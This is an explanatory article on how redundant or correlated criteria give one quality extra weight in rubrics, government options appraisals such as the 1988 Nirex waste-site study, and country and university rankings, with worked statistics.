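# Double counting from redundant and correlated criteria in evaluation

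## How overlapping criteria give one quality extra weight

Many evaluations score something on several named qualities, called criteria, and combine the scores into a verdict. A rubric lists the criteria with instructions for scoring each one, and often gives them weights. A teacher marks an essay for argument and for spelling, then adds the marks. A ministry choosing a hospital site scores each option on cost, travel time, noise and a dozen other criteria. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, have one model grade another's answers against a written checklist, and some use the resulting scores to train new models.

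Double counting occurs when one aspect of quality enters a total score through several criteria and so gets more influence than anyone intended. The usual warning sign is correlation, meaning that marks on two criteria rise and fall together across the things scored. This sign is unreliable because criteria that measure different qualities can still correlate strongly, while overlapping criteria may not correlate at all. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what a given correlation means.

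Suppose a marker scores essays out of ten for clarity, readability and accuracy, then averages the three scores. Clarity and readability are nearly the same quality, so a marker who finds the prose easy to follow will give high marks for both. Essay A gets 8 for clarity, 8 for readability and 5 for accuracy, an average of 7. Essay B gets 6, 6 and 8, an average of 6.7, and loses. If a single criterion, prose, replaces clarity and readability, essay A gets 8 and 5, an average of 6.5, and essay B wins with 6 and 8, an average of 7. The result changes because prose makes up two-thirds of the first average but only half of the second.

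### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight is the weight the scoring formula assigns it, which here is a third for each criterion. If clarity and readability both measure the same aspect of an essay, its prose, then prose has a nominal weight of 67%, where the designer presumably wanted 50%. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country rankings, gives the general rule that when two collinear (perfectly correlated) indicators enter an index with weights w₁ and w₂, the dimension they both measure has weight w₁ + w₂.

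Adding up nominal weights still understates the problem, because it leaves out how much each criterion moves the totals. For that one needs the effective weight, the share of the variation in total scores that a criterion accounts for in a given set of scored items:

effective weight of criterion i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, S) / var(S)

Here xᵢ is the score on criterion i, wᵢ is its nominal weight and S is the weighted total. The variance, var(S), is the average squared distance of the totals from their mean. The covariance, cov(xᵢ, S), is large when the criterion and the total rise and fall together. Since the weighted scores add up to S, the criteria's effective weights add up to 100%.

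Suppose the essay scores are standardised, meaning that each criterion has mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch. Clarity and readability correlate at 0.9, and accuracy correlates with neither. (For standardised scores, correlation and covariance are the same number.) Then:

- var(S) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) / 9 = 4.8/9
- clarity contributes (1/3) × (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 1.9/9, and readability the same
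- accuracy contributes (1/3) × (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/9

Clarity and readability therefore have effective weights of 39.6% each, and accuracy has 20.8%. Together, clarity and readability account for 79% of the variation in totals, compared with a nominal 67% and an intended 50%. The increase from 67% to 79% comes from the term 2 × 0.9. An essay that does well on clarity nearly always gets a good mark for readability too, so the pair's combined marks are more often very high or very low. An accuracy mark is as likely to offset the other marks as to reinforce them.

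An obvious fix is to weight clarity and readability at 25% each and accuracy at 50%. The pair's share of the variance in total scores then falls to 48.7%, about what the designer wanted. But if the two criteria were uncorrelated, the same weights would reduce their joint share to a third, so the designer needs to know how much criteria overlap before discounting them.

Differences in spread, as well as correlation, can make a criterion's effective weight differ from its nominal weight. A criterion on which every essay scores about the same has little effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. If accuracy marks in the example spread half as widely as the others, the pair accounts for 94% of the variation. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in their 2011 conference paper *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, explain that weights in a sum are rates of exchange. If one variable has twice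 the weight of another, losing half a point on it cancels a full point gained on the other. Designers tend to read the same weights as measures of importance, but importance in that sense depends on the variances and on how the variables move together. A student can use the nominal weight to see what one more mark for accuracy is worth, and an examiner can use the effective weights to see which criteria decided the order of the class.

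How the 79% divides between clarity and readability is partly a convention, because much of it belongs to both and the formula splits the shared part equally. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proved that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a total is unambiguously defined only when the components do not correlate. In the essay example, the formula attributes 40% of the variation in totals to clarity. Someone who knew only the clarity marks could predict 75% of it, because those marks also carry information about readability (the correlation ratio, which Saltelli and colleagues prefer, gives the same figure when the relations are linear). Someone who already knew the readability and accuracy marks could predict only a further 4% by learning the clarity marks. All three figures are correct, but they measure different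 things. The 79% for the pair is unambiguous because the pair as a whole does not correlate with accuracy.

### Why scores on two criteria move together

A correlation of 0.9 between two criteria has the same effect on the arithmetic whatever its cause, but whether something has gone wrong depends almost entirely on that cause.

Overlapping definitions are the clearest source of double counting. Scores for clarity and readability correlate because a marker applying the two definitions looks for the same features of the text and rewards them twice. Changing the rubric can fix this, either by merging the criteria, rewording them so that they no longer overlap, or splitting one weight between them.

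Distinct qualities that occur together can have an equally high correlation. In the OECD's example, an index of countries' readiness for electronic business, the percentage of firms using the internet and the percentage with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. A firm can use the internet without having a website, so the two indicators measure different things, and it is far from obvious that they deserve less weight. The OECD recommends a rule-of-thumb threshold beyond which correlation counts as a symptom of double counting, but it rightly adds that no threshold is enough without an analysis of what each indicator is meant to capture.

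A designer may include an indicator because she values what it measures for its own sake or because it is evidence of something else. An employer who wants staff to be both punctual and careful has no reason to discount either quality just because the two tend to go together, since a candidate with both is worth more to her. Correlation does matter when the indicators serve as evidence. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician reading two blood tests, CRP and ESR, which both go up when a patient has inflammation. The tests measure different things in the blood, but a physician who took two raised results as independent signs of inflammation would be overconfident. Two criteria with separate definitions can therefore count one thing twice if the evaluator uses both as evidence of it.

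In psychology, the **halo effect** is the tendency for a general impression, or one striking feature, to influence a rater's marks on separate criteria. A marker who loves the opening paragraph may be generous about clarity, readability and accuracy alike. The total then counts the marker's liking for the opening three times, even though the rubric never mentioned it. Rewriting the criteria's definitions will not remove this effect, because they did not cause it.

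A high correlation between two columns of marks does not reveal whether the essays or the marker produced it. The evidence suggests that comparing it with the real correlation between the qualities is not a reliable way to measure the halo either. In the experiment behind *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlation between the rated dimensions varied widely, some of them at once and some after a delay. The real correlation had only a small effect on the correlation between their ratings, and only extreme differences in it had a reliable effect. Raters overestimated the correlation only when the real one was small. A review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had managed to separate real from illusory halo in them.

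Prerequisites are the awkward case. A program that does not compile cannot pass its tests, so "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" will correlate. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a catalogue of faults in rubrics, uses this pair as an example of criteria that are not redundant, since each measures something distinct. That seems right for yes-or-no checks. If a third of the programs fail to compile, a third compile but fail the tests, and a third pass both, the two criteria correlate at 0.5. But the programs score 0, 1 and 2 points respectively, so the total counts each real improvement only once.

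Double counting is worse when criteria are graded. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored reports by AI research agents on five criteria, each from 0 to 3. Data integrity (whether the facts and figures are accurate) and execution precision (whether the requested calculations are right) correlated at 0.74, the highest of any pair. The paper attributes this partly to fabricated input data, which necessarily makes the calculations wrong too. An agent that invents a revenue figure and then does flawless arithmetic on it loses marks on both criteria, so the scoring penalizes one mistake twice and doesn't measure the agent's skill at arithmetic. The two definitions do not overlap, but adding the scores assumes something close to what decision analysts call preference independence, which means that one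 can judge how much a score on one criterion is worth without knowing the scores on the others. That assumption fails here because correct arithmetic on invented numbers is worth very little.

### Overlap that no correlation shows

Effective weights and correlations depend on both the rubric and the batch of items being scored, so a different batch changes them even if the rubric's wording stays the same.

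In the clarity and readability example, suppose each mark is the quality of the prose plus a small random error by the marker. In an ordinary class, prose quality varies a lot. If its variance is 0.9 and the variance of the errors is 0.1, the two criteria correlate at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, as before. Now suppose the marker uses the same rubric on essays that one professional editor has already cleaned up, which reduces the variance in prose quality to 0.01. The correlation falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. If accuracy varies as much as before, the pair now accounts for only 19% of the variation in totals.

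An analyst who saw only the edited batch would find three nearly unrelated criteria, as expected of a well-made rubric. The overlap does no harm when ranking those essays, but an unedited essay with muddled prose would lose marks on two of the three criteria. The problem is more extreme with pass-or-fail criteria. If every item in a batch passes both checks, neither result varies and the correlation between them is undefined.

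A low correlation between two criteria in a test batch is good evidence that nothing was counted twice in that batch, but weak evidence that their wording doesn't overlap, so someone has to read the wording to check. This matters whenever someone tests a rubric on one population and uses it on another.

### How many criteria a set is worth

With two criteria, it is easy to check their one correlation. For a long rubric, a convenient single figure is the effective number of criteria, which is the number of uncorrelated criteria that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use.

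The derivation compares variances. Take n standardised scores that do not correlate, and their average has variance 1/n, because highs on one criterion cancel lows on another. Take m standardised scores in which every pair correlates at ρ, and the average has variance (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. This is larger, since the part that the scores share never cancels. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives

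effective number of criteria = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The result is m when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. When the pairs correlate unequally, using their average correlation as ρ gives the same variance for an equally weighted total. In the essay example, the average of 0.9, 0 and 0 is 0.3, so the result is 3/1.6, or about 1.9, which is close to the two aspects the designer had in mind.

As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

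| Correlation between criteria (ρ) | 7 criteria | 20 criteria | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Shen and colleagues have a language model split broad criteria into finer ones, which increases the average rubric on one benchmark from 7.4 criteria to about 20. If the criteria correlate at 0.1, going from 7 to 20 adds as much information as 2.5 independent criteria. At 0.5, it adds only 0.15 of a criterion's worth, which hardly justifies scoring the extra ones. So it makes sense that Shen and colleagues also filter out redundant criteria and choose weights that allow for correlation.

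Research on forecasts and expert opinion has long recognised this ceiling. Sources whose errors depend on one another are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the upper limits on their precision "remarkably low". Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. By the formula, the nine are worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than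 one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

Criteria can be worth keeping even when their effective number is low. The five criteria of Asthana and colleagues have an average correlation of 0.60 across 210 reports, so by the formula they are worth about 1.5. Asthana and colleagues estimate, without a formal factor analysis, that there are two or three underlying factors. The formula gives a lower number because it measures how variable the average is, which a small but real second factor barely affects. A consultant with more than fifteen years' experience had already gone through a longer draft trying to make the criteria mutually exclusive, which suggests that duplicate wording is not the main reason for the correlation. Twelve of the reports passed at least 80% of the automatic checks and scored 2 or better on four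 criteria, but fell below 2 on the fifth. The failing criterion was execution precision in five of them, data integrity in four and format in three. Averages over all 210 reports reveal little about those twelve, and a client about to act on one of them would want to know which criterion it failed.

### Repeated readings of one trait

Correlation, a problem in the cases so far, is closer to a goal for people who write examinations. An arithmetic test has forty questions because any one answer depends partly on luck, such as a slip of the pen or a question the pupil happened to practise the night before. The questions overlap on purpose, so that averaging over many of them cancels out the luck and leaves the skill. *Composite Scores*, a textbook chapter on psychological testing, states that a composite is more reliable when its components are more reliable and more correlated.

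The mathematics is the same as before, read from the other side. Suppose that each of m scores consists of one trait plus independent noise, and that any two of them correlate at ρ. The reliability of their average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the trait, is

reliability = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. It is the effective number of criteria multiplied by ρ, or in other words the fraction of the ceiling that the set has reached. At ρ = 0.5 a single score has a reliability of 0.5, seven have 0.875 and twenty have 0.95. Seven criteria that correlate at 0.5 are thus a poor way to cover seven aspects of quality and a rather good way to measure one.

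Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, uses hypothetical but realistic data for a test with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions marked out of ten. The weights let the multiple-choice part supply 60% of the score range. In these data, candidates' true scores on the two parts correlate at 0.96, more than clarity and readability do in the essay example. Nobody would object to this as double counting, because both parts are meant to measure the same subject.

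Brennan computes effective weights separately for true differences between candidates and for random error. The free-response part accounts for 42% of the true variation, close to its 40% share of the score range, but for 68% of the error. As a result, the whole test has a reliability of 0.935, no better than the 0.938 of its multiple-choice part alone. Extra measurements improve a total only if the noisy ones are not weighted too heavily. An examiner may still want the free-response questions because they call for a different kind of work, but they do not make the total more precise here.

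The gain from averaging also depends on the noise being independent from one reading to the next, because averaging doesn't remove error that the readings share. Shared error was the problem with Kohli's nine judges, and it is why the halo effect is so damaging. When one enthusiastic reader marks an essay on five criteria, the marks look like five consistent readings of the essay, but they agree partly because the reader's mood affected all of them.

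Another argument for leaving repetition alone is that it may carry information about importance. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system in which language models write criteria from the standpoint of several different roles. The system deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. It keeps similar criteria on the reasoning that when several roles independently stress the same thing, it probably matters, and that merging the criteria would weaken it. The number of repetitions therefore sets the weight, which is defensible if the roles really are independent. But the errors of models from seven different families correlate strongly, so independence between roles played by language models is a lot to assume without testing.

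An evaluator can keep several measurements of one quality without changing the intended weights. The examiner with the essay rubric can first average clarity and readability into one prose mark, then give that mark half of the total. If clarity and readability measure the same quality with independent errors, averaging them raises the reliability of the prose mark from 0.90 to 0.95, and prose accounts for 49% of the variation in totals instead of 79%.

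## A government options appraisal and its test for double counting

Overlap between criteria is easiest to remove before anyone has scored the options, and decision analysts have a set of questions for finding it at that stage. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) lists them for British officials. It is a manual for comparing options, such as road schemes, when some of what matters has no price. One of its case studies is a 1988 search for places to bury radioactive waste. The analyst in charge later gave the scores and weights to a public inquiry, so we can check how well the questions worked.

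### From an objective to a weighted list

The analyst starts with one overall objective and keeps splitting it. Someone choosing a car might first separate cost from benefits, then divide benefits into safety, performance, comfort and so on. Safety might divide again into protection in a crash and the ability to avoid one. The analyst stops splitting an objective when someone can measure or judge every option on it. These final objectives are the criteria, and analysts call the diagram of the splits a value tree.

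Each option then gets a score on each criterion, usually from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. The assessors set the weights by swing weighting, which means judging how much the difference between worst and best on one criterion matters compared with the same difference on another. If the cars on a shortlist differ in price by only £200, price gets a lower weight than if they differ by £2,000, even from a buyer who cares a lot about money. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

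According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), officials deciding on public spending may now use the method only to sift a long list of options. They must compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The guide also warns against counting a benefit once in pounds and again as a criterion.

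### Checks on a provisional list

According to Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the first complete exposition of the method, a set of criteria should be complete, operational, decomposable, non-redundant and as small as possible. The Department for Communities and Local Government has a similar list of checks.

To check for completeness, the team goes through the value tree branch by branch and asks whether it has missed a major category of performance, or a criterion within one. To check for redundancy, it looks for criteria that are unnecessary because they are duplicates, because they are unimportant, or because all the options perform equally well on them. The department advises caution before deleting a criterion for that last reason, because a later option may do worse on it. To check for operationality, the team asks whether someone can judge each option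 on each criterion.

The department advises keeping the number of criteria as low as a well-founded decision allows. It gives no rule, but puts the typical range at six to twenty and says that a large and technically complex decision may need more than a hundred. Extra criteria take work to score and make the analysis harder to explain. If nobody is going to assign weights, people who scan a table of results may also give a topic more importance because it fills more columns.

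The two remaining checks, for preference independence and double counting, need more explanation.

### Preference independence

A weighted sum gives each point on a criterion the same value whatever the option scored on the other criteria. This is right only if the criteria are preference independent, meaning that an assessor can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others.

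An assessor comparing cars on price and interior quality can test whether the two criteria are preference independent. She first imagines that all the cars have shabby interiors and scores their prices, then imagines that they all have luxurious interiors and scores the prices again. If her scores stay the same, price is preference independent of interior quality. She then repeats the test the other way round, scoring the interiors as if all the cars had a low price and then as if they all had a high one. Most people would give the same scores each time, because they like a lower price and a nicer interior in any case. For them, the two criteria are mutually preference independent.

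Wine and a main course fail the test. A diner can usually choose between fish and steak without looking at the wine list, but how much she wants a particular red may well depend on which she ordered. Even this one-way dependence makes a weighted sum wrong. The simplest remedy is to score the main course and wine together as one criterion.

With three or more criteria, a stricter condition applies. As the Government Analysis Function states it, the rate at which someone would trade one criterion for another must not depend on the level of any third. A ministry that would spend an extra £1 million to cut journeys to a hospital by five minutes should be willing to do so whether the site is noisy or quiet. If an assessor says the answer depends on the noise, the condition may not hold.

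Preference independence differs from statistical independence because it depends on what the person choosing wants, not on how criteria correlate across the available options. Cars with better interiors generally cost more, but a buyer can still judge price and interior separately. A diner cannot judge a wine without considering the main course, even if the restaurant's wines and main courses are statistically unrelated.

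The department's main example of harmless correlation is a drug company deciding which compounds to develop. It scores them on commercial value and on unmet medical need. A widespread and serious disease makes both scores high, but whether adding them is double counting depends on what the company values. To test this, the company can imagine two compounds that cost the same to develop, will earn the same and match on every other criterion, except that A meets a greater medical need than B. If it prefers A, it values meeting medical need apart from the revenue, and the analyst should add both scores. If it is indifferent, as a maker of generic drugs might be, it values meeting medical need only for the revenue, and the analyst should not give medical need its own weight.

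### A means listed beside its end

The generic manufacturer's mistake would be to list a means alongside the end it serves. To find the ends, the department suggests repeatedly asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is no further answer. A car buyer who counts safety features such as side bars cares about them because they reduce injuries, so reducing injuries is the end. Similarly, the Government Analysis Function would leave the number of trainers out of a tree that already includes training capacity, since hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity.

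Noise and the annoyance it causes are another such pair. Suppose a ministry cares about noise from a new hospital only because it annoys the neighbours. One possible site is loud but in open country, where it would annoy nobody. The other is fairly quiet, but many of the thousands of people living around it would hear the hospital. The first site scores 0 for quietness and 100 for freedom from annoyance, and the second scores 100 and 0. With equal weights they tie at 50, although the first is better on the only thing the ministry cares about. The two criteria rank the sites in opposite orders, so a check for high correlation would miss the fault. Among sites where the louder ones annoy more people, the scores would correlate and annoyance would get about twice its intended weight.

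The Department for Communities and Local Government expects the test for preference independence to reveal double counting, because an assessor scoring a duplicate criterion will want to look back at the scores on the first. This seems too optimistic, because an acoustic engineer can score loudness without asking about annoyance, and a social researcher can score annoyance without reading the decibel figures, so neither will look back. The question about the two compounds works better. If two sites annoyed people equally, would the ministry pay anything for the quieter one? If it would, perhaps because of wildlife, the tree should include disturbance to wildlife. If it wouldn't, quietness should have a weight of zero. Swing weighting should give the same answer if the assessors hold annoyance constant while they think about loudness.

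The department thinks public decisions are particularly prone to double counting, partly because officials want to show how a scheme affects different groups. Transport appraisals sometimes list both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. Showing both can help people understand a scheme, but the analyst should remove the repetition before anyone uses the table to choose between schemes.

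### Thirty criteria for a radioactive waste site

Nirex, the company set up to build an underground repository for Britain's radioactive waste, had reduced more than 500 possible sites to twelve by mid-1988. It asked decision analysts at the London School of Economics to help choose a few for investigation. Specialists in geology, transport, safety, planning and costs met five times that autumn and split one offshore site into two, making thirteen options.

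Their value tree had thirty criteria on four main branches: four for cost, nine for robustness (confidence that a site would perform as expected), eight for safety and nine for the environment. Cost had a weight of 100, robustness 20, and safety and the environment 10 each, so cost supplied 71% of the total. Phillips was the analyst in charge, and his evidence to the inquiry, *Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Recommending Sites to be Investigated for their Suitability*, explained that the weights applied to the differences between these sites, all of which had already passed a sift for safety. The differences in cost mattered ten times as much as the differences in safety, which did not mean that money was ten times as important as safety.

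The highest correlation that might suggest double counting is between the repository's capital and operating costs, whose scores correlate at 0.98 across the thirteen sites. Yet no cost is counted twice, because construction spending appears only under capital cost and spending on running the repository only under operating cost. The group also set the weights in proportion to the ranges in pounds. Capital costs ranged over £1,650 million and got a weight of 100, while operating costs ranged over £3,300 million and got 200. A pound therefore counts the same under either criterion, and adding the two costs together first would not change the ranking.

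Careful definitions prevented some overlap elsewhere. One safety criterion is the yearly radiation dose to the most exposed person from a "naturally evolving" repository. That wording excludes people who drill into the repository by accident, a risk with its own criterion. Two others cover the total dose to society over separate periods, one for the first 100,000 years and the other from then until 100 million years. The individual and collective doses come from the same leaks, and the scores for individual dose and long-term collective dose correlate at 0.79. But the group gave the individual dose 3.18% of the total weight and the two collective doses only 0.41% between them, so any double counting would be small.

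The official *Assessor's Report* to the inquiry identified one pair of criteria that might count the same thing twice, human intrusion and resource sterilisation. The chance of human intrusion depends largely on whether later generations will want to drill or mine at the site. Resource sterilisation covers the minerals that nobody could extract once the repository was in place. Valuable minerals make a site worse on both criteria, so the assessor found "some duplication". The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.22. The correlation rises to 0.61 for the ten sites not labelled offshore, but that is entirely due to one site that did badly on both.

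The department's question about two otherwise identical options suggests that counting both criteria is mostly legitimate here. If two sites had the same risk of intrusion but only one would put a valuable coal seam out of reach, most people would prefer the site that left the coal accessible, because losing coal is a separate harm from irradiating miners, even though both have the same cause. In any case, resource sterilisation had 0.26% of the weight, so it could change a site's total by about a quarter of a point out of 100.

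A better candidate for double counting is the yearly distance that waste trains would travel through towns, which is an environmental criterion. People presumably object to these trains partly because of accidents and radiation, which the safety branch already includes. Scores for this distance and for fatal transport accidents among the public correlate at 0.69. But the distance had a weight of only 0.26%, so the overlap again made almost no difference.

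The group did find that the number of criteria was affecting the weights. It had added up the weights of the criteria on each smaller branch, then checked whether the sums looked right. Two criteria for geological certainty added up to 82, which the group thought too low and raised to 100. The six criteria for the repository's robustness added up to 290, which it thought too high and reduced to 250. The department points out that the group raised the weight of the branch with fewer criteria and lowered that of the branch with more. This check takes little effort and catches the inflation that comes from splitting a topic into many criteria. The final figures may not include the adjustments, though, because the cumulative weights in Phillips's evidence still correspond to 290.

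Phillips did not test every pair of criteria for preference independence. He argued that the extra work was unjustified for a shortlist, that violations usually have no real consequence, and that his weighting method would normally have revealed any serious ones. The earlier sift also helped, because it is more reasonable to let a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another once every site is at least acceptable on every criterion. These are good reasons to expect few interactions between criteria, but they are weaker evidence that no criterion repeated another.

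The branch weights mattered far more than any overlap. In the main analysis, Sellafield B, the site Nirex eventually pursued, scored 87 and Site 6 scored 85. With equal weights on the four branches, Site 6 led 80 to 77. The inspector at the inquiry thought that safety should have had more weight and that Nirex should have examined Site 6. Nirex lost its appeal in 1997, as the parliamentary science office POST (1997) records.

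### Scoring criteria that interact

*Interacting criteria*, a web page from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, describes two approaches to criteria that interact. The analyst can remove the interaction by merging criteria or finding cleaner measures, or can keep the criteria and replace the weighted sum with a formula that allows for interaction. The main such formula is the Choquet integral.

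It needs a weight for every combination of criteria as well as for each one alone. The weight of a combination is the total, as a fraction of 100, that an option would deserve if it scored 100 on those criteria and 0 on all the others. With two criteria, the pair together has a weight of 1, and the formula is

total = lower score + (higher score − lower score) × weight of the criterion with the higher score

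The reports by AI research agents, in which correct arithmetic on invented figures was worth very little, are a natural use for it. Suppose that accurate data alone has a weight of 0.4 and correct arithmetic alone has 0.1. The two weights add up to less than 1 because each quality is worth more when the other is present. Three reports with the same plain average then get different totals:

| Data | Arithmetic | Plain average | Choquet integral |
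|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 30 | 60 | 30 + 60 × 0.4 = 54 |
| 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 + 60 × 0.1 = 36 |

When criteria overlap, their separate weights add up to more than 1. If clarity and readability each have a weight of 0.8, an essay with 90 for one and 30 for the other gets 30 + 60 × 0.8 = 78, because the second criterion can add little to the first. If the criteria are complete duplicates, both weights are 1 and the total is the higher of the two marks. This works poorly when the marks are two imperfect measurements of one quality, because the total always uses the mark with the more generous error.

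The formula's great disadvantage is that it needs so many judgements. A set of n criteria has 2ⁿ combinations, including the empty one. The empty combination always has a weight of 0 and the full one a weight of 1, so the assessors must supply up to 2ⁿ − 2 weights. That is 62 for six criteria, 1,048,574 for twenty and more than a billion for the thirty in the Nirex tree. Analysts can reduce the work by allowing interactions only between pairs, which leaves n(n + 1)/2 − 1 free values, or 209 for twenty criteria. For most lists it is easier to merge or reword the criteria that cause problems. If only two criteria interact and both are worth keeping, the analyst can use the Choquet integral for that pair alone, which requires two judgements, and put the result into an ordinary weighted sum.

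## Country and model rankings whose weights do not mean what they say

The Nirex analysts could word their criteria so that they did not overlap. People who rank countries or universities have less freedom, because they mostly use statistics collected by other organisations. They choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, assign weights that add up to 100% and publish the weighted average. Most readers assume that an indicator with a weight of 20% determines about a fifth of the result.

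In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) compared the nominal weights in six published indices with the measured importance of the indicators. The two hardly ever matched, and in most of the indices no set of positive weights would have made them match. Part of the gap, though, comes from the way the paper measures importance.

### The correlation ratio

Their measure asks how much less the totals would vary, on average, among countries that all had the same score on one indicator. The statistician Karl Pearson called it the correlation ratio in 1905:

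correlation ratio of indicator i = var(E[S | xᵢ]) / var(S)

S is the total, and E[S | xᵢ] is the average total of the countries that score xᵢ on the indicator. The numerator is the variance of these averages. A ratio of 0 means the average total is the same at every level of the indicator, and a ratio of 1 means the indicator determines the total exactly.

Suppose two countries score low on an indicator and have totals of 80 and 100, two score in the middle and have 20 and 40, and two score high and have 80 and 100. The average totals at the three levels are 90, 30 and 90, with a variance of 800. All six totals have a variance of 900, so the correlation ratio is 800/900, or 0.89. The ordinary correlation is zero, because the relation is U-shaped and the best straight line through it is flat. The correlation ratio detects such relations, and when the relation is a straight line it equals the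 squared correlation.

In real data, countries rarely have exactly the same score on an indicator, so Paruolo and colleagues plot the totals against the indicator and fit a smooth curve. They find the curve's height at each point by fitting a straight line there, giving most influence to the countries with similar indicator scores. Their estimate is the variance of the curve's heights divided by the variance of the totals.

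The analyst has to decide how wide a range of countries counts as "similar". A very wide range gives a straight line, while a very narrow one makes the curve follow individual countries and pushes the ratio towards 1. One way to choose the width is to leave out each country in turn and pick the width whose curve best predicts the missing totals. The choice can matter a lot in a small sample. In the Index of African Governance, with 53 observations, the ratio for participation and human rights is 0.44 with a straight line, 0.63 with the width chosen by prediction and as high as 1.00 with other widths.

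Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio to effective weights, which assume linear relations and can be negative, so they don't divide the variance into proper shares. But a negative effective weight shows that an indicator tends to be lower when the total is higher. The correlation ratio can't show this because it is never negative. The ratios also don't add up to 1 when indicators correlate, because each one includes variation that the indicator shares with the others.

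### Two rankings, with weights and measured importance

The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by health, education and income. In 2008 the *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranked universities partly by asking academics and employers which they thought best. The last column below shows each ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for its index, for easier comparison with the nominal weight.

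| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human Development Index, 2009** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| **University ranking, 2008** | | | |
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
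| Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

Enrolment has a third of GDP's weight in the Human Development Index, yet their correlation ratios are nearly the same. The four indicators have an average correlation of 0.74, so countries rank in roughly the same order on each. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that the weights are "little more than cosmetic".

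That is right about the ranking, but it doesn't mean that countries get more credit for enrolment than the United Nations intended. Suppose the four indicators vary equally and every pair correlates at 0.74. Enrolment then has a correlation ratio of 0.73 but an effective weight of only 10.5%, close to its nominal weight. Life expectancy has a correlation ratio of 0.84 and an effective weight of 34%. Enrolment's ratio is high because rich, healthy countries also send more people to school, so enrolment predicts the rest of the index. A country that raises its enrolment score by one point still gains only a ninth of a point in the total.

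The index also shows little sign of double counting. Literacy and enrolment both measure education, but the designers gave them a combined weight of one third, the same as health and income each received. By the formula for the effective number of criteria, the index is equivalent to about 1.2 uncorrelated indicators, because countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others.

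The university ranking looks more suspicious. The two opinion surveys have half the nominal weight but 61% of the summed ratios, presumably because academics and employers admire many of the same universities. If both groups are reporting a university's general reputation, reputation counts twice. The number of teachers per student, meant to represent teaching, has a fifth of the nominal weight but only 9% of the summed ratios.

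In a rival ranking from Shanghai's Jiao Tong University, the indicators overlap by definition. Five of them count things such as Nobel prizes and journal articles. The sixth is the weighted average of those five divided by the number of academic staff, so a Nobel prize counts under its own heading and again in the sixth indicator. The sixth has only 10% of the weight and usefully adjusts for size, but it does not measure a separate kind of achievement.

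Correlation can also reduce an indicator's influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave its headings "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" equal weights of about 29%, but their correlation ratios with the overall score were 0.64 and 0.06. Some of the index's headings correlate negatively, one pair at −0.62, so a country's losses under one heading tend to offset its gains under another.

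### Dropping or discounting an indicator

According to the OECD, index designers who worry about double counting often keep only indicators with low correlations, or give less weight to the correlated ones. Dropping one of two indicators is plainly right if they are exact duplicates, but otherwise the designer loses whatever the dropped indicator alone measured.

An indicator may still be important by the correlation ratio after it is dropped. For example, suppose a university ranking uses reputation, research and teaching, all standardised. Reputation correlates at 0.6 with each of the others, which don't correlate with each other. With equal weights, the correlation ratio is 0.90 for reputation and 0.47 for research and for teaching. If the designer drops reputation and averages the other two, reputation still has a ratio of 0.72, while research and teaching have 0.50 each. Reputation still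 predicts the total because universities that do well on both research and teaching generally have a good reputation.

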